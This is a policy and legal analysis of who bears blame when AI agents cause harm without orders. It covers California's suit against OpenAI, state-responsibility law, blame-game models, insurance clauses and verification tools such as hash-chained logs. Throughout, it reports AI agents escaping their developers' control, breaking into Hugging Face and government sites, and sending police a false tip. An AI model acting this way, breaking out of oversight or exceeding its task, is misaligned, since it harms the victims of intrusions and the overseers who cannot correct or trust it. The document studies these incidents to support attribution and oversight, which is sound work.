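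California has made both arguments in court. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office announced the lawsuit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) and set out the allegations in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state relies on two laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances, which are activities that harm or endanger a community.

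California's unfair competition claim is partly about OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, which the state alleges were misleading. The nuisance claim is about the danger to anyone with an internet-connected computer. California argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. If a court accepts this argument, the state does not have to show that a human ordered the attack or explain why the agents carried it out.

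The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission that its agents escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. This suggests a continuing danger, but only incidents before the attack on Hugging Face help show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The warnings OpenAI's staff received in May and June are therefore more useful for showing this than the total number of escapes.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that California was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. If other laboratories had the same problem, OpenAI may look less careless, but it will also find it harder to argue that nobody could have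 foreseen the attack.

California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. The court might count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. Even so, court-ordered changes could well matter more to OpenAI than the penalty. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

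A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The California complaint cites the access to Australian government websites, but Australia is not a party to the case. Any civil penalties would go to public funds in California. A court order requiring OpenAI to contain its agents better could still protect Australia, because the company runs its tests from the United States.

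## Who gains from saying that a rogue AI did it

If investigators conclude that nobody ordered an attack, the injured state loses its main argument for countermeasures and has to rely on regulators, courts or the host country's help. A state that did order the attack would benefit if others believed that an AI had acted on its own. Victims may also prefer not to blame a state. A government may want to avoid a confrontation it would lose, and a company's insurance may cover an attack by criminals but not one by a foreign state.

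### What a guilty state would gain and admit

Suppose an intelligence service paid a contractor to steal staff records from another country's health ministry with an AI agent. If the service's government blames the agent, the ministry has to prove that the service instructed, directed or controlled the theft, as Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires. The service keeps the records, and the ministry's allies may see less reason to retaliate.

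The government could tell this story in several ways, each with its own drawbacks.

| Claim | What the state gains | What it admits |
|---|---|---|
| A private company's agent overreached | The theft is not the state's act unless the victim proves a link under Article 8 | It knows of the theft and can order the company to hand over records |
| Our own agency's agent exceeded its orders | Other states may be less angry | The agent was the state's, and the state could not control it |
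| An agent with no operator used servers in our country | No organ or contractor of the state appears to be involved | It knows of the agent and may have a duty to shut it down |

The second claim is the weakest in law, because a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their orders. The first is more useful, but the ministry would ask for the company's records, and a government that refused to provide them would look guilty. It would also have trouble denying a failure of due diligence, because it has already admitted knowing about the theft. Some governments may dislike all three claims because they want rivals to think their cyber forces are under firm control.

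### Force majeure

A state might accept that the agent was its own but argue that force majeure excuses what happened. Under Article 23, reproduced in Trans-Lex's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts 2001* (2001), an act is not wrongful if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, made it "materially impossible" to meet the obligation. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of a storm that drives a state aircraft into another country's airspace.

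Force majeure does not excuse a state merely because an obligation was very difficult to meet. France had promised New Zealand that an agent who helped sink the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* would stay on a Pacific island for three years, but it brought him home early for medical treatment. In 1990 an arbitral tribunal rejected France's plea of force majeure because the defence requires absolute and material impossibility.

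An intelligence service whose hacking agent escaped would struggle to meet these conditions. After the incidents of 2026 it could hardly call an escape unforeseen, and it could have kept the agent off the internet. Even if it met them, Article 23 has two exceptions:

- *The state's own conduct.* The excuse fails if the situation is due, alone or in combination with other factors, to the conduct of the state invoking it. The commentary rules out situations that a state caused by neglect, even if the injury was accidental. A service that switched off an agent's safeguards and connected it to the internet would probably fail here. But the commentary leaves room for a state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith.
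- *Assumed risk.* The excuse also fails if the state accepted the risk. The commentary interprets this narrowly, and expects the state to have accepted the risk unequivocally towards the countries to which it owes the obligation. Running a dangerous test might not be enough, but a treaty promise to answer for all of one's agents would be.

A state would have a better case if, for example, invading troops seized its laboratory and released an agent that the state had properly contained. Even then, the Articles leave open whether the state must pay compensation.

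Force majeure is also hard to reconcile with a denial that the agent's conduct was the state's. It excuses "an act of a State", so a government that relies on it accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the conduct was its own. Lawyers can argue both points in the alternative, but the public may notice that the two arguments conflict.

### Four earlier claims

When a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it regretted the balloon's entry into US airspace "due to force majeure". Its statement, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Unintended Entry* (2023), described the balloon as a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that winds had blown off course. Fortune (2023) called the statement relatively conciliatory.

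The US government did not believe it. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a trip to Beijing, and on 4 February a US fighter shot the balloon down. Andrew Erickson (2023), a scholar of China's military, summarises a briefing that General Glen VanHerck gave two days later. VanHerck thought China planned such flight paths to observe particular places. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on February 15, 2023* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused the United States of using the incident as an excuse for sanctions.

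China's account may have been partly true. In September 2023 the top US general, Mark Milley, told CBS News that the balloon had collected no intelligence, and the programme reported a leading theory that it had blown off track. But Radio Free Asia's *Did a US official deny the Chinese balloon’s spying activities?* points out that Milley still called it a spy balloon. If he was right, China lied about the balloon's purpose, which made its true account of the route hard to believe. The United States Institute of Peace's *Beijing and the Balloon* also considers whether China's military was trying to sabotage relations with Washington, and finds the answer far from clear. A government's diplomats may not know what its own military ordered, and the same could happen with an AI agent.

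India's claim of an accident had a better reception. On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian missile landed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, damaging property but killing nobody. Two days later India said a technical malfunction during maintenance had caused the launch. The United States said it saw no sign of anything but an accident. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar strike and held back because something seemed wrong.

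The circumstances supported India's account, since it had no obvious reason to fire a single unarmed missile at a nuclear-armed neighbour. India also admitted the missile was its own. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure, a more embarrassing explanation than a malfunction. Pakistan still called the inquiry inadequate because only India had conducted it.

In June 2017, when reporters asked about hacking and foreign elections, Russian President Vladimir Putin denied any state involvement. He compared hackers to artists who wake up in a good mood and start painting, and suggested that patriotic ones might attack Russia's critics unasked. US intelligence agencies had already concluded that he had ordered a campaign to influence the 2016 election, and in 2018 US prosecutors charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with related hacking. At a summit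 that July, President Donald Trump appeared to accept Putin's denial, but the next day he said he accepted the US agencies' conclusion.

Claims like Putin's are hard to disprove because some hackers do act without orders. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) recounts that after attacks on Estonian websites in 2007, which many people blamed on Russia, Estonia fined one of its own citizens, an ethnic Russian. But unlike a patriotic volunteer, an AI agent that a company has asked to tidy a spreadsheet has no reason to attack a country's enemies, so a government that blamed such an agent would have to explain what led the agent to that target.

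The fourth claim concerned software. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused the discount and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia said that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay about C$812. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is close to the view that an AI system is a tool of whoever deploys it.

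Of the four, only India admitted ownership, identified the people at fault and punished them. A state that blamed an AI agent might be more credible if it did the same and let outsiders examine the evidence, but a guilty state would have the most to fear from that examination.

### Has anyone used the excuse in 2026?

No government is publicly known to have answered an accusation of a cyberattack by saying that an AI acted alone. The closest case involves the UK's AI Security Institute, which called its agents' actions "unsanctioned", but it disclosed them itself and was not answering a foreign accusation. Governments may have had little occasion to use the excuse. Taiwan, for example, did not officially accuse any state of the July campaign.

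Companies have often said that no human directed their agents. OpenAI said this about the Hugging Face intrusion, but it acknowledged that the agents were its own. In *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Werner, a consultant at Trend Micro, calls "The AI acted on its own" the industry's favourite excuse. He thinks the claim is true but irrelevant, because the company chose to build the system, loosen its safeguards and test it, and then failed to contain it. His article is an opinion piece and does not cite a company that escaped responsibility this way.

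Individuals may have more to gain, since many crimes require intent. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes a "responsibility gap", in which an AI agent commits a crime that neither its user nor its developer intended, and the law cannot treat the agent as a criminal. In one of his scenarios, the user is anonymous and nobody knows their intent. Such a user could have wanted the crime. Krook proposes holding users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, which would make blaming the AI much less useful.

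### Would the public believe it?

Research on politicians suggests that a false excuse can help the person who gives it. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested what happens when a politician dismisses a true scandal as fake. The liar's dividend is the benefit a liar gets because people know that convincing fakes exist.

They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned from text or video about a real scandal involving one of four politicians. Some then read a made-up reply in which the politician called the story fake. In one version, the politician stressed that it is hard to know what is true, and in another, the politician urged supporters to rally against opponents.

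When the reports were in text, both versions raised support for the politician, the first by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21 across the studies. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of participants opposed a politician who did not reply, compared with 32 to 34 percent for one who claimed the report was fake. The claims also won over some supporters of the other party and worked better than an apology. They mostly failed against video, although the appeal to supporters had some effect in one of the two experiments that used it.

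The evidence in a cyber case is usually text, such as logs and transcripts, which few people can check, so a state might get a similar benefit by blaming an AI. But Schiff and colleagues studied politicians who falsely denied that an event had happened, whereas a state that blames an AI agrees that the event happened and disputes who chose it. Participants also judged politicians from their own country, and they might be less generous to a foreign government. Carro and Lagnado's study is more relevant. It found that people blame a user less when the AI chose the crime, though its participants knew for certain what had happened.

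### When a victim should blame

A victim's government can find an implausible excuse useful. When Israel destroyed a Syrian nuclear facility in 2007, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. Edwards and colleagues explain such silence with a two-player model they call the blame game.

1. Player A decides whether to attack player B. If it attacks, A gains *G* and B loses *L*.
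2. B decides whether to blame A. If A is vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, blame costs A an amount *l* and earns B a gain *g*.
3. If A is not vulnerable, A loses nothing and B pays a cost *C*, perhaps because it looks weak or A hits back.
4. If B stays silent, it pays *n*, for example in public anger.

B may not know whether A is vulnerable. If B thinks the probability is *v*, blaming A gives B an average of *v* × *g* − (1 − *v*) × *C*, while silence gives it −*n*. Blaming is better when

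*v* > (*C* − *n*) ÷ (*g* + *C*).

Suppose that *g* is 4, *C* is 6 and *n* is 1. B should blame A if *v* is greater than 0.5. If public anger raises *n* to 4, the threshold falls to 0.2. A government that wants a pretext to punish A has a larger *g*. If *g* is 14 and *n* is 1, the threshold is 0.25, so this government will reject A's excuses on much weaker evidence.

A victim that knows which type of attacker it faces loses less by blaming an attacker that is not vulnerable than a victim that doesn't know. But it loses more by staying silent, because people expect a government that knows the culprit to act. It always blames a vulnerable attacker, and blames the other type only if it would lose more by staying silent.

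A always attacks if it is not vulnerable. If it is vulnerable and expects blame, it attacks only when *G* is greater than *l*. If B is too unsure to blame on a guess, A attacks unless it thinks the probability that B knows A's type is greater than *G* ÷ *l*. Edwards and colleagues conclude that B rarely deters attacks just by getting better at attribution, and has to reduce A's gain or make blame more painful. They also note that an accident can end a peace between two states if the victim blames the other side, which then considers attacking.

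The model has no undirected agents, but one can extend it. Let *u* be the probability B gives to the explanation that nobody ordered the attack, and assume that blaming an innocent state also costs *C*. Blame now pays off only if somebody gave the order and A is vulnerable, so B should blame A when

(1 − *u*) × *v* > (*C* − *n*) ÷ (*g* + *C*).

With the original numbers and a *v* of 0.7, B stays silent once *u* is greater than about 0.29. A guilty state therefore only has to convince B that there is a 30 percent chance that the AI acted alone. The excuse may also calm the public, and if *n* falls from 1 to 0, B stays silent once *u* is greater than about 0.14. If the excuse also makes blame less damaging to A, more attacks become worthwhile. With a *G* of 2 and an *l* of 5, A attacks an unsure victim if it thinks the chance that B knows its type is below 40 percent. That threshold rises to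 80 percent if *l* falls to 2.5.

### Deterrence when nobody may be guilty

Baliga and colleagues' model of imperfect attribution has several potential attackers, so it can show how an excuse used by one state affects the others. It works in four steps:

1. One of the states may get an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it.
2. The defender sees evidence that may point to the wrong state, miss an attack, or suggest an attack that never happened. The last error is a false alarm.
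3. The defender works out how likely each state is to be guilty and retaliates against any state above its threshold.
4. Each state anticipates this. It attacks if the benefit is greater than the extra risk of retaliation that attacking brings. Only the extra risk matters, because the defender might retaliate by mistake even if the state does nothing.

The probability that state *i* is guilty, given a certain piece of evidence, is

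β*ᵢ* = γ*pᵢ*π*ᵢ* ÷ [*n*π₀ + γ Σ*ⱼ* *pⱼ*(π*ⱼ* − π₀)].

Here *n* is the number of states, γ is the chance that one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and *pᵢ* is how often state *i* takes it. The evidence appears with probability π*ᵢ* if state *i* attacks and π₀ if nobody does. The sum covers all the states.

Baliga and colleagues cite an apparent Russian attempt to get into the Democratic National Committee's voter database in 2018 as an example of a false alarm. The intruders turned out to be hackers that the Michigan Democratic Party had hired for a security test. In their model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence.

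One could extend this model by treating an undirected intrusion as a false alarm, because the defender sees signs of an attack that no state chose. Suppose that every month one of two rival states, A or B, with equal probability, gets an opportunity to attack. Evidence pointing to A appears in 60 percent of A's attacks, 10 percent of B's and 1 percent of months without a state attack, and likewise for B. If each state attacks at a fifth of its opportunities, there is a 77 percent chance that A is guilty when the evidence points to it. If AI agents raise the false alarm rate from 1 to 5 percent, that chance falls to 55 percent. A defender that retaliates only when it is at least 70 percent sure of the attacker would then no longer retaliate on this evidence.

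The states can take advantage of this. When false alarms are rare, the defender reaches 70 percent once each state takes more than about 11 percent of its opportunities. When false alarms are more common, each state can take up to about 39 percent before the defender reaches that level. These numbers are invented, and the comparison is imperfect because an undirected intrusion, unlike a false alarm, does real damage, so the public may demand that somebody be held responsible.

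Another result is that states carrying out false-flag attacks prefer to imitate an attacker that is aggressive and easy to detect and identify. By the same reasoning, a state that wanted to blame an AI would choose to frame a developer whose agents often overreach and leave recognisable traces. A developer that publishes its incidents may therefore be easier to frame than one that hides them, unless it can show from its records that the agent was not its own.

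Better evidence can also help a guilty state. Baliga and colleagues imagine that US investigators learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses. When the investigators don't find it, they suspect North Korea less. In this example, North Korea then attacks in a third of cases instead of a quarter. Investigators who learned to find orders in developers' records might similarly be too quick to clear a state when they found none.

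A defender could announce in advance that it will hold a state answerable for what certain agents do, whoever gave the order. In the model, a defender that can commit to the best policy faces fewer attacks from every state. Edwards and colleagues describe a comparable policy from 2008, when Israel warned Hamas, which governed Gaza, that it would hold Hamas accountable for rockets fired by another group, Islamic Jihad. They report that Hamas usually restrained Islamic Jihad afterwards. A defender may also deter attackers by signalling how strongly it can retaliate, according to Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*.

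Such a policy would sometimes punish a state that had done nothing wrong, and a countermeasure against that state would be unlawful. But routinely accepting the excuse is also dangerous. Alexander Wolitzky, who helped create the model, told MIT News that always retaliating against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran impunity. A government whose first instinct was to blame a rogue AI would give all four countries impunity.

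### Which culprit a company prefers

Companies have a financial interest in attribution because many insurance policies exclude acts of war. After the NotPetya attack, the drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. Its insurers refused to pay because Russia's military had allegedly launched the malware. In June 2018, the insurer Zurich refused a claim of more than $100 million from the food company Mondelez. Less than four months earlier, Britain and the United States had publicly blamed Russia, which gave insurers an argument for denying victims' claims.

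Merck won in a New Jersey court in 2021 and again on appeal in 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on an accounting software company, whether or not a government was behind it. Merck therefore did not have to dispute that Russia was responsible. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024. Mondelez and Zurich had settled in 2022, so no court ruled on the exclusion in their case.

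Insurers then rewrote their policies. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023. At a minimum, the exclusion had to cover attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The policy also had to explain how the parties would attribute an attack to a state. Under an early set of model clauses, attribution depended mainly on whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located blamed another state. Until it did, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference that another state was responsible.

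These clauses apply to operations "by or on behalf of a state". A victim with such a policy would therefore prefer that the blame fall on criminals or a private company's runaway agent, while its insurer would prefer that it fall on a state. Suppose an agent shuts down hospitals across a country, and the evidence is as strong as in the health ministry example. Before the foreign developer's logs arrive, the probability of state direction is 64 percent. An insurer that has to show that a state was more likely than not responsible could then refuse a hospital chain's entire claim. If a guilty state could have produced the logs, their arrival lowers the probability to 48 percent, and the insurer has to pay.

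A company's security chief may want to blame a foreign intelligence service, since being breached by one looks less careless than being breached by an AI agent that found a password online. Its lawyers may prefer to blame a developer they can sue. Foreign states are generally immune from such claims, and a US judge dismissed the Democratic National Committee's lawsuit against Russia for that reason in 2019.

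The company whose agent did the damage would rather say that the agent overreached, because liability insurance usually excludes harm that the policyholder intended. But insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI as well. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some types of liability policy, which applies to any use of AI by anyone.

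Under wording that broad, the insurer can refuse the claim whether or not anyone ordered the break-in. A consulting firm whose AI agent broke into the health ministry might then prefer to blame the contractor who left the password online. This argument would probably fail if the exclusion covered any loss connected with AI, because the firm's agent used the password.

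## How states could check one another's claims

If the break-in at the health ministry was an accident, the foreign government can say so, but a government that had ordered the break-in could say the same thing. The ministry therefore needs evidence that an honest government could easily provide and a guilty one could not. Some of that evidence has to exist before the break-in, because a guilty government can fake records once it knows what investigators will ask for.

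The following table shows whose cooperation each kind of evidence requires and which secrets it puts at risk.

| Evidence | Who must cooperate | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logs fixed in advance | The developer or operator, and somebody abroad who stores the hashes | Few until there is a dispute, then customers' prompts and the developer's methods |
| Agent identifiers | The operator, the issuer of the identifier and the sites that the agent visits | Which customer runs which agent |
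| Hosting records | The hosting firm or cloud provider, and usually its government | Other customers' activity, including that of intelligence services |
| Supervised reruns | The developer and its government | The model's hacking skills and the weaknesses of its safeguards |
| Outside investigation | Everyone who holds relevant records | Potentially all of the above |

### Logs fixed before the dispute

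A developer can make later changes to its logs detectable by chaining hashes together. For each new entry *eᵢ*, it computes

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*),

where H is the hash function and *hᵢ₋₁* is the hash of the previous entry. Anyone who alters the entry for 02:14 also changes every hash after it. The developer could send its latest hash every hour to a university abroad, which would learn nothing about the contents. After an accusation, investigators could recompute the chain and compare it with the hashes that the university had kept.

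The developer can prove that one session was in the log without revealing the other sessions. It can combine the hashes of its sessions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. For a log of about a million sessions, the proof consists of that session and 20 hashes.

A match shows that nobody has altered the log since the deposit. A guilty state could still have logged an innocent task from the start, but it would have had to prepare this cover story before the attack. In the worked example, a guilty state had a 0.3 chance of producing the developer's logs, which left the probability of an undirected act at 0.51. If advance deposits reduced that chance to 0.05, the probability would rise to 0.86.

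### Identifiers and hosting records

An issuer could check who operates an agent and give the agent a credential for signing each request. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests, but the signature does not identify the user. If the consulting firm's agent had signed its 900 requests with such a credential, the ministry could have asked the issuer for the firm's name. The issuer could keep the name secret until a court or an agreed investigator asked for it.

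An identifier shows whose credential an agent used, but not what anyone told the agent to do. Someone could also steal the credential or run an agent without one. Identifiers may still help expose a false excuse. If a government blames a company whose agents always sign their requests, it has to explain why the requests to the ministry were unsigned.

Hosting records are useful because the company that holds them is often neither the victim nor a suspect. They can show who rented a machine, how the customer paid and when the machine was running. Bollinger and colleagues also suggest looking at unusual bills and purchases of computing power. They point out that cloud providers and model vendors can see the most revealing traces but are not the organisations now monitoring for AI safety risks, and they call for formal arrangements to share this data. These arrangements would not help if the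 operator used its own hardware, or if the accused state controlled the hosting firm.

### Supervised reruns

A developer could rerun the agent on its own premises while foreign experts watched, without handing over the model's weights. If the agent often broke into a simulated ministry when given only the innocent task, the claim that nobody ordered the real break-in would be more plausible.

A few clean runs would not prove the opposite. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the report on a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. If an agent breaks in once in every five runs, the chance of seeing no break-in in 20 reruns is about 1 percent. If it breaks in once in every thousand, that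 chance is 98 percent, and the experts would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one break-in.

The experts also need to know they are testing the right model. The developer could deposit a hash of the weights in advance, but it would have to keep that version available. Even then, a state that had secretly trained the model to attack would pass this test. Refusing to allow a test is only weak evidence of guilt, because an honest state might also refuse to keep the experts from learning how well its best model can hack.

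### Who could investigate

METR could read OpenAI's transcripts because the company agreed. A suspicious government would want a say in who investigates, and would want the investigators to be able to ask for records the developer had not offered. Other fields have tried several ways of organising such investigations.

In 2018, member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) created a team to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks. They did so over Russian opposition, after Russia had vetoed the renewal of an earlier joint investigation with the United Nations. In 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons in Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria did not cooperate, but inspectors already had samples from the stockpile it had declared years earlier, and the sarin used in the attacks had matching impurities.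 Like hashes deposited before a dispute, the samples gave inspectors something to compare later evidence against. The team can also blame non-state groups, and in 2024 it attributed a 2015 attack to Islamic State.

Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, air-crash investigations aim to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the plane may send representatives. A similar arrangement for AI would let the developer's country take part without admitting wrongdoing. But investigators usually find a plane's flight recorders in the wreckage, while an AI agent's records may be in another country, controlled by the government the victim suspects.

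A crash investigation can also leave open who gave an order. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. After three days of denials, Iran admitted it had shot the plane down by mistake, and later said the air defence crew had fired without authorisation. Iran led the investigation because the plane had crashed there. The flight recorders could show what happened on board, but not what commanders had told the air defence crew. In 2021 a Canadian government team found no evidence of premeditation, but criticised Iran for not supporting its account with evidence. An AI agent's log could likewise miss the instructions that matter if they passed between people.

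RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a consortium of experts from companies and universities investigate cyberattacks at a victim's request and publish its findings. The proposal excluded governments so that an accused state could not easily dismiss a finding as its rival's propaganda. But the consortium would lack intercepted communications, which are often the best evidence that someone ordered an attack, and it could not compel anyone to hand over records.

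Bollinger and colleagues propose a federated international body to monitor for AI systems that are out of control. It would be independent of AI developers and of any single country, rely mainly on public evidence, and access confidential data through governments' AI safety institutes. They think philanthropists could fund it now. They acknowledge that public evidence alone is not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The body would monitor AI systems rather than judge disputes between states, but it could help establish how often agents cause harm without orders, which investigators need to know to set a prior.

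### Why no such body exists for cyberattacks

The OPCW team depends on a treaty that bans chemical weapons, requires members to declare their stocks and allows inspections. States have no comparable treaty for hacking tools, and many use them to spy on each other. A body that named culprits would therefore embarrass many of the governments whose support it needed.

Governments with good intelligence also have little to gain from joining the body. They would have to share intercepted messages with it or accept findings by people who had not seen those messages. They can already make joint accusations when it suits them, as Britain and the United States did over NotPetya. Governments that expect to be accused have even less reason to join.

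RAND's consortium would need money and a reputation for neutrality, but not a treaty. Microsoft, which sponsored the RAND study, sells software and so has an interest in how investigators explain attacks on it.

Countries might more readily accept a body that investigates only when a government claims that an AI agent acted without orders. An honest government would benefit from having someone confirm its claim, and no government would have to open its records unless it used this defence. A guilty government could avoid investigation by staying silent or denying everything, but it would then lose the defence.

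### Early notice

A government can also make its claim that an incident was an accident more credible by reporting it before anyone accuses it. As an invented example, suppose a government warns the victim within a day in 60 percent of accidents but in only 10 percent of the attacks it has ordered. If the probability of an accident starts at 50 percent, a warning raises it to 86 percent and silence lowers it to 31 percent. Silence is less informative if the government may not have known what a private company's agent was doing.

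A guilty government could also send a warning once it had the records it wanted. The most convincing warning therefore comes while the agent is still active and includes what the victim needs to stop it, such as the addresses and passwords it is using.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a similar rule for nuclear weapons in September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Both sides promised to report any unidentified objects or signs of interference that their warning systems detected, and to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond their own territory towards the other side. They would mainly use the Washington-Moscow hotline for urgent messages.

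The agreement gave states no way to check whether a reported accident was genuine. It could still prevent a misunderstanding, because a country that intended a surprise attack would have little reason to help destroy its own weapon. Governments also controlled all the weapons involved and could expect to hear about an accident, whereas a government may depend on a company to report an accident involving an AI agent.

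### The US-China channel

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They match closely, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks covered uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to the news site Arab48.

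The two governments have not published a threshold for using the channel. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes two experts who expect different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry and copied 3,000 staff records, that would require a warning under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

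Triolo also says both governments would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Two months of further talks have produced few public details. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent repeated on 10 November that there would be a direct channel for serious incidents and added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues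 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a less specific account, in which Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

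If both governments stand by Bessent's version, a state would find it harder to blame its military's agent for a major attack, because doing so would mean admitting that it had broken the agreement. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. It is also unclear which operations count as major.

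The incident channel does not solve the problem for other countries. Neither government has announced a role for Australia, for example, although an American company's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Bessent describes alerts about a country's own models, so it is also unclear who should give the warning when someone in Brazil runs a Chinese open-weight model.

### The US practices of October 2026

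On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of overseeing the agents. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

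Several of the practices would help a foreign investigator. Companies should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs of an agent's actions and reasoning, and preserve the model's weights and test environment as far as an investigation requires. They should have people and models from a different family check key facts. They should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff.

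The definition has a drawback in disputes between states, because a company can call something a control incident only if it has already decided that nobody gave the order, which the other government may doubt. The definition also excludes cases where an outsider hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, because the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, even though the victim suffers the same harm.

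The logging advice mainly protects against agents tampering with the records. The company or its government may still be able to change a log that an agent cannot edit. To convince a foreign government, the company would also have to deposit hashes of its logs with someone its own government doesn't control.

Incident reporting also runs through national agencies. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should meet any legal duties to report and voluntarily share details of control incidents with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. If a foreign ministry is a victim, the company might notify it, but the ministry has no similar access to the reports that the US agencies receive. It may also distrust an account that has passed through an American intelligence agency.

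The practices are aimed mainly at organisations that train and test advanced agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the victims of this year's incidents neither trained nor tested such agents. He also criticises the agencies for leaving out records of the accounts and access tokens that agents use, which a victim can often collect without the developer's help. He says about half of the roughly 30 cases that four laboratories disclosed reached an outside party. In one, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police, and nobody noticed for 72 days.

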